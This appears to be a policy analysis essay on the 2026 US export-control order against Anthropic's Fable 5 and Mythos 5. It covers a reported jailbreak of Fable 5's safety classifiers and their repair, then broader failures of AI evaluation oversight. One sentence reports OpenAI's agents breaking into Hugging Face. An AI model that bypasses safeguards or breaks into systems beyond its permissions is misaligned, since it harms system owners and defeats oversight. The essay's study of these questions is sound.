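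Meanwhile, researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify flaws in software, and Amazon told Anthropic about it. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that day, and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models. Two people familiar with Amazon gave this account to Herrera and Nolan. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

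Other accounts of Amazon's role conflict with this one. *The Once and Future Fable 3* cites a *Financial Times* report that Jassy discussed only broader concerns about AI. It also cites an anonymous source who said that the White House had asked Amazon to test Fable 5. If that source is right, the researchers may have been testing whether anyone could get any hacking help from the model, which could be possible even if Fable 5 was no more dangerous than its rivals.

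On Friday, officials tried for hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said that in a 1 p.m. call, officials gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without giving further details. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic would need a licence before any foreign national anywhere could use either model, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times. He cited rules on foreign military intelligence, but Harvard Law Review notes that he did not say which military intelligence uses the models made possible. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, because US export law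 treats giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

Senior Anthropic technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks ended on Tuesday with the controls still in place. On 26 June Lutnick allowed approved organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", the danger that the model would reach the wrong people. Lutnick cited "significant progress" in the negotiations, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The government withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American organisations at first. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's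 AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

### What each side said about the bypass

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump and used to run AI policy at the White House, gave the government's case in a post on 13 June. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had come forward with the bypass, that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, and that officials had then acted reluctantly. Tom's Hardware reports the post in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Others spoke anonymously to Axios and Politico, and IAPP relays Politico's reporting in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Anthropic responded on 12 June and at greater length on 30 June, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

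| Point in dispute | Government officials | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the bypass released | The use of a cyberweapon, in Sacks's view | A few simple flaws in software and, in one case, code showing how to exploit a flaw |
| Whether other models were as dangerous | No other model passed the bar that Mythos had set | Many weaker models could find the same flaws |
| Anthropic's chance to respond | Officials begged the company for hours to cooperate | Officials set a 90-minute deadline and gave no details |
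| The evidence | Officials felt that Amazon's findings were "proof" | The government had given only verbal evidence |
| What should happen | Anthropic should fix the bypass, and the government would then lift the order | A narrow bypass should not lead to the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users |

The two sides were comparing different things. The official who said that no other model matched Mythos was describing its full hacking ability without safeguards, while Anthropic was describing what Fable 5 produced once someone had used the bypass. A model can be uniquely dangerous without safeguards even if a particular bypass yields nothing unusual. To choose between the two accounts, one would need to know whether this bypass could unlock more dangerous abilities.

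Anthropic argued that Amazon's bypass was minor. Fable 5 relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests and answers. Because classifiers make mistakes, the company set them to block many requests that were probably harmless. Someone who gets past them may therefore get answers only to those requests, and not reach the abilities that make Mythos dangerous. Anthropic ranked Amazon's bypass below narrow bypasses that release something harmful, and well below universal ones.

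The company then ran the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 were among those that identified the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the code that exploited one of the flaws. Anyone could buy these products, so a rival could easily have exposed a false claim about them. But the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5, and a more determined attacker might have got more. Anthropic's first statement had also described only "minor vulnerabilities" and left out the exploit code. An official who had read Amazon's report might well have concluded that Anthropic was playing down the findings.

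*The Once and Future Fable 3* illustrates the government's best argument with a bear that escapes from its cage and eats two flowers. The escape matters even though nobody is hurt. Anthropic had repeatedly said that abilities like those of Mythos were too dangerous for general release, and its safeguards kept them from the public. Two days after the launch, officials learned that someone had bypassed them. On Friday morning they could not know how far a skilled attacker might extend the method. An attack on a bank would be irreversible, unlike taking a model offline.

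This is a good argument for suspending the model over a weekend, but it gets weaker with each day that officials could have used to test the model and remove the doubt. The same commentary proposes a test using valuable software with an unrepaired flaw that Mythos can find and exploit but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 can't. One group would attack the software using Fable 5 and the bypass, without being told where the flaw is, and another would try with the weaker models. If the first group did better, that would show that the bypass adds real danger. The government had more than two weeks to run such an uplift study.

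Both sides agree that officials asked Anthropic to act and that the company kept the models running until the letter came. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the bypass or pause access. *The Once and Future Fable 3* calls the order foolish but argues that Anthropic should have withdrawn Fable 5 at once and made its case afterwards, so that companies would be in the habit of complying when a request had better grounds. The refusal left officials with fewer mild options, but it is not evidence about how serious the bypass was.

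Officials also gave reasons largely unrelated to the bypass. One told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported suspicions that a group linked to China had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the bypass. *The Once and Future Fable 3* cites reporting by The Verge that traced the concern to a brief incident some weeks earlier.

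A better classifier on Fable 5 would solve neither of these problems, but the order on Mythos 5 seems to need a reason of this kind. Only trusted partners could use Mythos 5, and Anthropic had deliberately given it fewer safeguards. A way around Fable 5's safeguards is therefore weak evidence about the danger of leaving Mythos 5 with those partners.

### Did the NSA confirm it?

According to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*, the White House asked the NSA to check Amazon's findings, and the agency agreed that Fable 5's safeguards could be removed. On this account, the NSA had about a day for the check, between Jassy's call on Thursday and the government's ultimatum on Friday.

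The account doesn't quite match what Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said such assessments were the job of CAISI, the testing institute in the same department. He also confirmed that the order had not gone through a review by other agencies and said none was required. An informal NSA check could still have taken place, but eWeek's report is the only source for it.

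Even if the report is accurate, it may not contradict Anthropic's account, because "stripped away" is ambiguous. It could mean that a bypass had defeated one block, which Anthropic accepted, or that all of Mythos's hacking abilities had become available, which it denied.

Another report helps to explain why officials were so alarmed. TechSpot's *Anthropic Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems* suggests that Mythos broke into classified systems within hours. It relies on an article in *The Economist* about a disclosure by Senator Mark Warner, who had heard it from General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. If that is true, a complete bypass of Fable 5 would have been extremely dangerous. But the report is about Mythos and doesn't show that Amazon's bypass unlocked anything close to those abilities.

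### What the outside experts knew

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the research paper at Anthropic's request. She helped write the international standards for reporting software flaws and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, whose order she criticised. She told *The Atlantic* that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Moussouris gave her reading in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers had used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Their paper therefore did not show Fable 5 discovering an unknown flaw in real software. Moussouris considered what the model did to be ordinary defensive work and disputed that it was a bypass. She also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would only make the model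 worse for defenders.

She had seen export rules do unintended harm before. In 2013 an international agreement restricted exports of "intrusion software" in language so broad that it also covered much of the work of reporting and fixing flaws. She was one of the technical experts who spent years negotiating exemptions for defenders. That history is a good reason to expect side effects from the order, but it doesn't show how dangerous Fable 5 was.

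Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who now works at the startup Corridor, organised an open letter to the Commerce Secretary, much of which Kahn (2026) quotes in Fortune. The signatories conceded that Mythos-class models "are quite good at finding flaws and weaponizing exploits" but denied that they were uniquely good at it. They said GPT-5.5, Anthropic's latest Opus and Sonnet models, and Kimi could review code in a similar way. They also wrote that AI had been finding flaws and producing working exploits at superhuman levels since the previous year, and that Fable 5's protections were so aggressive that security specialists joked about them on launch day. They asked the government to lift the controls and re-examine the analysis behind them.

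Moussouris was among the early signatories, and within three days of the order about 100 security professionals had signed, including academics and employees of Nvidia, Adobe, Zoom, Google and Sophos. The signatures are weaker evidence about the bypass Amazon found than their number suggests. Moussouris, whom Anthropic had chosen as a reader, believed that she was the only outside expert who had read the paper, and she wrote that her colleagues had not. The signatories are good witnesses on whether rival models offered similar help, because they knew first-hand how they used other models and what they would lose without these two.

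### Who stood to gain or lose

Anthropic had the most at stake. It had just raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed to list its shares, so it had a strong incentive to call the bypass minor. Its comparisons with other models deserve more weight than its descriptions of the bypass because outsiders could repeat the comparisons.

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Companies do not usually exaggerate defects in products they partly own, so the investment makes Amazon's report more credible. Amazon may not have foreseen what officials would do with the report, and as a large supplier of cloud computing to governments, it also had reasons to help them. Its spokesperson said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

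Several officials had already quarrelled with Anthropic. Sacks had called the company "woke", and in October 2025 he accused it of using fear to capture its regulators. He denied that the order had anything to do with these disputes, but Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. According to Kahn, an unnamed source told Axios that the administration saw Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", and suggested that Anthropic's choice of her had made things worse. Her politics could be a reason to ask for a second reader, whom officials could have named themselves, but they don't change what was in the paper.

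The signatories work in security and wanted their tools back, but some of their employers had other interests. Google, for example, sells models that compete with Anthropic's and might have gained from a longer shutdown, so its employees had little commercial reason to sign.

### What ended the order

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic, it blocks that technique in over 99% of cases and sends the blocked request to the less capable Opus 4.8. The figure applies to one known technique and does not show how well the safeguards would work against a new one. Even for this technique, a 1% failure rate matters if an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says the rare answers that get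 through lack the detail an attacker would need. The company also keeps customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during everyday programming. Moussouris's prediction was therefore partly right. Anthropic could block the behaviour, but only by making the model somewhat less useful to the defenders she was worried about.

CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic reports that the institute's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong", referring to both the old and new safeguards. If that represents CAISI's view fairly, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness was the official reason for the order. But this is Anthropic's account, and it doesn't make clear whether CAISI reached this view before 12 June or during the negotiations.

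The company also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards. It said it would quickly share what it learns about significant bypasses and misuse, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work with the government and other developers on a voluntary industry standard. It had also begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for rating how severe a bypass is.

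These commitments are mostly about future models and would not have made Fable 5 any safer on 1 July, so the government evidently wanted more from the negotiations than a repair. On safeguards, it settled for less than it had reportedly demanded. Herrera and Nolan write that officials had insisted on safeguards nobody could bypass, which many experts consider impossible for any current model. Lutnick said in his announcement, quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, that the department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". US law did not require companies to get such approval before releasing a model.

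### The request to OpenAI

The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, its next model. Axios reported in late June that OpenAI had gone through government reviews of the model and called them unsustainable. The request counts against the theory that officials only wanted to punish Anthropic. It also fits an official's statement two weeks earlier that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration.

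The government still treated OpenAI more gently than Anthropic, making a request rather than issuing an order. But a request is hard to refuse when the government has just shut down a competitor's models. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process. A request also gives outsiders even less to examine than Lutnick's letter did.

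### What kind of divergence was this?

On the public evidence, the government restricted Fable 5 more than expert assessment supported. Amazon showed that the safeguards had a gap, but nobody has shown publicly that the gap gave users anything they could not get from GPT-5.5. Anthropic's tests and Moussouris's reading both indicate that it did not. This evidence is thin, since it comes from one expert and a company with a stake in the outcome, but the government has offered nothing specific against it.

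The two sides disagreed partly about how much of Mythos's ability the bypass released, which testing could have settled. They also disagreed about the stakes, because some officials thought any failure of the safeguards around such a model was unacceptable. These officials would probably have wanted a pause even if they had accepted all of Anthropic's findings. Their view is defensible, given that the product had been on sale for three days.

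The main problem was a lack of disclosure. Lutnick gave no reasons in his letter, Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence, and Kessler referred to an evaluation without giving its results, so outsiders can't tell how well grounded the order was.

CAISI's assessment as it stood on 12 June would be the most useful document to see. If its testers had warned that the bypass could be extended to more dangerous abilities, the order followed expert advice and there was little divergence. If they had already judged the safeguards strong, the department overruled its own specialists. An NSA test in which Fable 5 did something that only Mythos could do would also vindicate the order. The calls from the other five companies might vindicate it too, if any of them reported a different and worse bypass. Proof that a Chinese group had reached Mythos would justify controls on Mythos 5, regardless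 of the facts about Fable 5. Internal messages might instead show that officials had decided on the controls before hearing from Amazon and were waiting for a reason to impose them.

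## By what routes do decisions come apart from the evidence?

It is still unclear whether officials followed their own testers' advice or overruled it when they took Fable 5 offline. Similar doubts surround other American decisions about frontier AI. The process that leads from testing to a decision can go wrong at any stage: testers have to produce a finding and report it honestly, officials have to know which results matter, and someone has to weigh the finding against other aims and then act.

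Decisions depart from the evidence by seven main routes: secrecy, loss of independence, a single body that sets the standard and applies it, pressure from interested parties, a poor proxy for risk, a competing goal, and inaction. One decision can involve several. Each route also has an innocent version that looks much the same from outside, so a critic needs evidence that would exist only if the suspicion were correct.

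### Evidence that outsiders can't check

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the order on Fable 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the agency that protects civilian federal networks, 60 days to develop a classified way of testing how well AI models can hack. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give agencies access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and can help choose those partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order creates no power to require a licence.

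A classified test may be sound, but any errors in it are harder to find. UK AISI disclosed the setup error in its Zero Energy test, so anyone could discount the result. If the American benchmark has a similar fault, only people with clearance can find it, and many of them may have helped to build the test. Officials then act on the score, and a developer that thinks it is wrong may be unable to say why, because the agencies share their assessments only "as appropriate".

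The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, notes that the order doesn't define a covered frontier model. The order added a classified threshold that determines which models the government asks to see early. NIST's earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency either.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued under the freedom-of-information law to obtain the government's framework for reviewing models. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the White House science office released 132 pages in response, but blacked out nearly everything of substance. The readable parts showed little more than that Michael Kratsios, who runs the office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussion. Deana El-Mallawany,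 the group's lead counsel, called such secrecy "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and said that the lawsuit would continue.

The blacked-out pages are only weak evidence that the framework is bad. American agencies routinely withhold internal policy discussions, and a test of hacking skills may include unpublished attacks. Suppose a government with a sound framework would black out pages like these 80% of the time, and a government with a poor one 90% of the time. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should then raise the chance of a poor framework from 50% to 53%.

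Secrecy about matters that no attacker could use would be more telling. On 3 August, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about several such matters (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They asked which officials judge a model's risk, whether independent experts can take part, and how a company can submit technical evidence or appeal. They also asked how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk. The senators accepted that part of the answer might have to be classified. Six weeks later, the framework was still secret. A hacker would learn little from an appeals procedure, so security is a poor reason for withholding one, though it is also possible that no procedure exists.

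### An assessor that depends on the decision-maker

Testers can lose their independence even if nobody tells them to change a result. If the officials who use the findings also control the testers' jobs, budget or right to publish, the testers learn which results cause trouble. They may soften a sentence or postpone a test until next year. The officials then read an assessment that suits them and take it as confirmation.

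Critics see this danger at CAISI (now CAISSI), the Commerce Department's testing institute. In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run it, then replaced him within days. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, gives the official account that the department decided to go in another direction while Burns was still onboarding. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed him four days into the job, partly out of antipathy towards Anthropic. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a *Washington Post* report that the White House acted after realising he had worked at Anthropic. Burns might have had a conflict of interest in testing Anthropic's models, but he could have stayed out of those tests, and the government was in an open dispute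 with the company at the time.

His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months, the Commerce Department confirmed to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). NIST director Arvind Raman became acting head (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026). The department gave no public reason for the resignation and expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, according to The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*. Raman was still acting head in November.

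The institute had meanwhile lost some control over what it published. In May, the Commerce Department removed details of its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation, according to Transformer. In June, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told the institute to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented the executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* repeats this account, which relies on unnamed sources. In a letter dated 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican who supports the administration's efforts to secure critical systems, asked the White House to let the institute publish its research as far as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

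*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press (AP) story from November, contains the most serious allegation. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The institute's formal position is unchanged, and NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes it as a research unit that reports directly to the NIST director. The White House didn't answer AP's specific questions about the institute, but pointed to a new body, the Super Intelligence Force, and to a report on risks that Trump had commissioned from his council of science advisers.

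AP also reported that the institute had stopped publishing its research, but that is an overstatement. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, six weeks after the reported pause. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed the cyber range The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17 of 32, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. NIST also lists assessments of two models from the Chinese company Z.ai. In October the institute, CISA and the NSA jointly issued guidance on handling AI incidents (2026), and in November the institute published its draft on uplift studies.

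None of the assessments NIST lists since the pause is primarily about an American model. This is consistent with officials withholding awkward results, since Washington welcomes findings that Chinese models lag behind. But differences in access could also explain it, because the institute can test Chinese open-weight models without an agreement, whereas American developers share unreleased models in confidence. The list was also lopsided before June, and its last pre-release test of an American model dates from when the institute was still called the US AI Safety Institute. The pause may therefore have changed less than the headlines suggested.

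Under Trump's AI Action Plan, the institute was supposed to study Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results as appropriate. In a letter of 13 August, the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) complained, citing reports, that it no longer published them. An administration might hide such findings while negotiating with Beijing, but it would have little reason to if it wanted to look tough on China.

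A lack of money could explain some of this. AP puts the institute's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The think tank IFP puts the operating budget at $15 million and estimates that the institute would need at least $84 million a year for the Action Plan's tasks on AI readiness. Some people quoted by AP think closer ties to the White House could bring more prominence and perhaps more funding. The National Research Council committee took a similar view in 1983 when it advised against moving risk assessors out of the agencies they serve.

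Nobody has publicly shown that officials altered one of the institute's findings. A draft that differed from the published version would be strong evidence of that, and so would a former tester's account of a cancelled test. The events of 2026 show that the institute would have little protection if officials tried to alter a finding. Its director can lose the job in four days, and it has no settled right to publish.

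### One body that sets the standard and applies it

The Federation of American Scientists objects to the NSA's role under Executive Order 14409. It reads the order to mean that the agency's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, and that no outside body with the relevant expertise can catch mistakes.

The text is less clear. It requires three agencies to build the benchmark and determine the threshold, then adds that "such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA". Read literally, "such a determination" refers to the threshold, which leaves open who applies it to a particular model. Budd read the same passage as letting the director decide when to share assessments with developers. If careful readers disagree about who decides what, it will be hard to hold anyone responsible for a mistake.

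Suppose the Federation is right, the threshold is a score of 60, and a model that worries the NSA scores 57. The agency can lower the threshold to 55, and nobody outside will know that it was ever 60. It can also raise the threshold for a model it would prefer not to delay. The staff may do this in good faith, because a surprising result can mean that the threshold was badly chosen. But after a few adjustments, the test mostly confirms what the agency already believed. A dated record of the threshold would let an auditor with clearance see whether the agency changed it before or after the results came in.

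The NSA also has an interest in the outcome, because a lower threshold gives it early access to more models. In a memorandum of 5 June, Trump told the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. This interest is a reason for someone other than the NSA to check the threshold, though it doesn't prove that the threshold is low.

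There are still good reasons to combine the two jobs. Few organisations know as much about breaking into computers as the NSA, and a second assessor would take time and money. The director must also consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, though all of them work for the same president. NIST, which publishes many of its testing methods, has a consulting role in the wider project, but the director doesn't have to consult it on this determination. The Federation would have federally funded research centres check the NSA's work, but the agencies would still make the final decision.

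### Interested parties

Companies, investors and campaigners can influence what officials think the evidence shows, often without saying anything false. A company may release only its reassuring test results, fund research on questions that suit it, or speak to an official just before a decision. The official then weighs a sample that someone else has selected from the evidence, as legislators did for years with tobacco.

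Executive Order 14409 may be an example. Trump rejected an earlier draft hours before he was to sign it on 21 May, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns, and signed a scaled-back version in June. This account comes from a note by BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, which includes comments from a managing director who is a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance. Commenting on such drafts was part of Sacks's role as an adviser, but as an investor he may also have stood to gain from lighter rules.

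Judging Sacks's influence would require both drafts and a record of what he told the president. If he pointed out a technical mistake, such as a test that nobody could finish in the time allowed, he brought the order closer to the evidence. If he only said that companies would dislike a rule, he did not, though the change could still have been sensible. Trump's own stated reason was that he didn't want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead in AI, as quoted in *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026). He could have held that view without Sacks's influence.

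Lobbying sometimes favours more scrutiny. According to AP, OpenAI asked policymakers to give the federal testing institute more money and support. Government testing may help a large developer reassure its customers, but it also produces evidence that the developer doesn't control. Officials could hardly exclude companies anyway, because companies hold most of the data.

The institute's remit makes this dependence worse. NIST describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research, and also puts it in charge of unclassified evaluations of national security risks. Testers who deal with companies every day learn things they would otherwise miss. But because the testing agreements are voluntary, a developer that disliked a report could refuse to submit its next model. If the institute were giving in to this pressure, it would treat companies that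 have signed agreements more leniently than those that haven't, even when their models performed alike on the same tests.

### A measure that no longer tracks the risk

Regulators often can't measure danger directly, so they use something easier to measure. For AI, they have usually chosen training compute. This worked reasonably well while the most capable models were also those trained with the most compute. Legislators then wrote a fixed number of operations into law, and that number stayed the same as developers found ways to get more capability from less compute.

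DeepSeek's R1 shows how far the two can separate. A common estimate of training compute is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. DeepSeek built R1 on its V3 model, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, and the further training for R1 added comparatively little. R1 was among the most capable models in the world when it came out. Yet it took about a third of the computation at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and about a thirtieth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

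Training methods improve every year, which makes a fixed computation threshold a less reliable guide to a model's abilities. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations today, and the requirement falls by two-thirds each year. After three years it takes about 3.7 × 10^24, well below the Californian threshold. Developers can also distil a model, which means training a smaller one on a larger one's answers. According to MeriTalk, the Trump administration has considered sanctions against Chinese companies over allegations that they did this with American models. A model can often solve harder problems when given more computing time to answer, which a measure of training computation doesn't count.

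Companies can also design products to stay under a fixed limit. In 2022 the US restricted chip exports to China based on the chips' processing power and the speed at which they exchange data. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 with slower connections, and DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. The government tightened the rule in 2023.

Compute still has an advantage over any test of ability, because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, when there is no model to test. Compute is also easy to calculate and hard to dispute. European legislators allowed for its weaknesses by letting a developer above the threshold argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and by letting the European Commission designate models below the threshold as posing such a risk. Relying on compute causes decisions to diverge from the evidence when regulators have test results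 showing that models below the threshold match those above it, but legal duties still depend on the number alone.

Executive Order 14409 avoids this problem by using hacking ability instead of compute. But hacking ability is also a proxy if officials treat it as a measure of overall danger. A model that could help a novice grow a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model.

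### A goal that outweighs the assessment

Officials may accept an assessment but decide that something else matters more. Critics say this happened in 2025, when the US government allowed Nvidia to sell advanced AI chips to China.

In April of that year the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20, a chip that the company had designed to comply with the 2023 rule. Nvidia told its investors that the government was concerned the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In July the government changed its mind, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay it 15% of the revenue from H20 exports to China. In December Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could also buy the H200, in return for 25% of the revenue. According to Nvidia's specifications, the H200 can perform more than six times as many operations per second as the H20.

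The government gave several reasons. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July that Washington wanted Chinese developers to become dependent on American technology. He also linked the sales to a trade deal under which China would supply rare-earth magnets. Sacks argued that a ban would hand the Chinese market to Huawei, whose profits would pay for better chips. In December Trump cited American jobs and taxpayers, and said that Nvidia's newest chips would stay off limits.

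Twenty security specialists and former officials wrote to Lutnick in July to oppose the H20 sales. They argued that the chip, though slow at training models, was very good at running them and therefore not outdated. The government's own assessment of the danger also seems to have changed little. On the day of Trump's H200 announcement, the Justice Department announced a case against people accused of smuggling H100s and H200s to China, and a federal prosecutor described such chips as integral to modern military applications.

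When a decision changes but the assessment does not, the most likely explanation is a competing goal. The payments support this reading, because a 25% share of the revenue does nothing to keep a chip out of a military laboratory. But Sacks also made a security argument, that the sales could slow Huawei's progress and so reduce the risk in the long run, even if they raised it at first. Evidence can test this claim, and the early evidence was unfavourable. Within weeks of the July decision, Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the H20, so Washington could not count on Chinese dependence on American chips.

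Trade, jobs and diplomacy are legitimate aims, and an assessment of a chip's military uses can't determine how much those aims are worth. Others can judge the choice only if officials state how much risk they are accepting and what they expect in return. In 2025 officials were much more specific about the revenue than about the risk.

### No decision at all

A government can ignore evidence without formally deciding to. This can happen when several agencies could respond to a warning but none has to do so by a particular date. Meanwhile, companies make voluntary promises and public attention shifts elsewhere.

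In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The letter appeared in the same month that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 5 August, Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, sent Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questions about oversight of unreleased models after that break-in and similar incidents at Anthropic (Office of Senator Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026).

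The administration's main response to the summer's events came on 29 September, nine weeks after the letter, when it presented an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with AI companies. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with the companies rather than regulate them. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", but by November his administration had not said how it would monitor them, according to AP.

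Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force a few days after the accord, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports. It is meant to carry out the accord with six frontier developers. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, may allow industry leaders to set up their own organisation for safety and security standards. Companies would then help write the standards for judging their own models.

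The accord is a decision about regulation, and Vance gave a reason for it. It doesn't settle the employees' request for an international effort to pace AI development, since it has companies police themselves at home. In October, Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations still listed US-China dialogue among the issues the new force should take up.

Officials may have considered the employees' request and rejected it for good reasons. People who build these systems are well placed to judge how quickly AI is automating their work, but whether to slow that automation is a policy question. Any international effort would probably need China's participation, and nine weeks is a short time for diplomacy. The report that Trump commissioned from his science advisers may also be a step towards a decision.

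A government that considers advice and rejects it usually leaves some trace, such as a reply that gives reasons or names the evidence that would change its mind. If the science advisers publish their report and no official has to respond by a set date, a lack of action more likely means that nobody made a decision.

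## What happened when regulators of other technologies departed from expert advice?

Outsiders often can't tell whether a decision about a frontier AI model followed expert advice, because the evidence is secret or only months old. Regulators of medicines, aircraft and crops have left fuller records, and in some cases enough time has passed to check who was right. US officials approved an Alzheimer's drug and let an airliner keep flying, although expert assessments weighed against both decisions. They also refused to let shops sell a contraceptive without a prescription, and several European governments banned genetically modified crops, after experts had judged these products safe. In 2025 the US health secretary dismissed every member of a committee of vaccine experts and chose their replacements.

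### A drug with one good trial and one bad one

Aducanumab is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, tested it in two large trials of the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE, and stopped both in March 2019 because they seemed bound to fail. After analysing more of the data, Biogen reported that patients on the high dose in EMERGE had declined 22% more slowly than patients on a placebo, but the high dose had not helped in ENGAGE.

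The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, had to decide whether to approve aducanumab. Its own staff disagreed, with a critical statistical review and a glowing clinical one, according to Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say*. On 6 November 2020 the FDA took the matter to a standing committee of outside specialists. The questions below follow the FDA's *Draft Questions* (2020), and the vote counts come from BioSpace (2020) and Alzheimer Europe's *FDA Advisory Committee does not recommend approval of Aducanumab*.

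| Question to the committee | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does EMERGE, viewed without regard to ENGAGE, provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does a smaller early study, PRIME, provide supporting evidence? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
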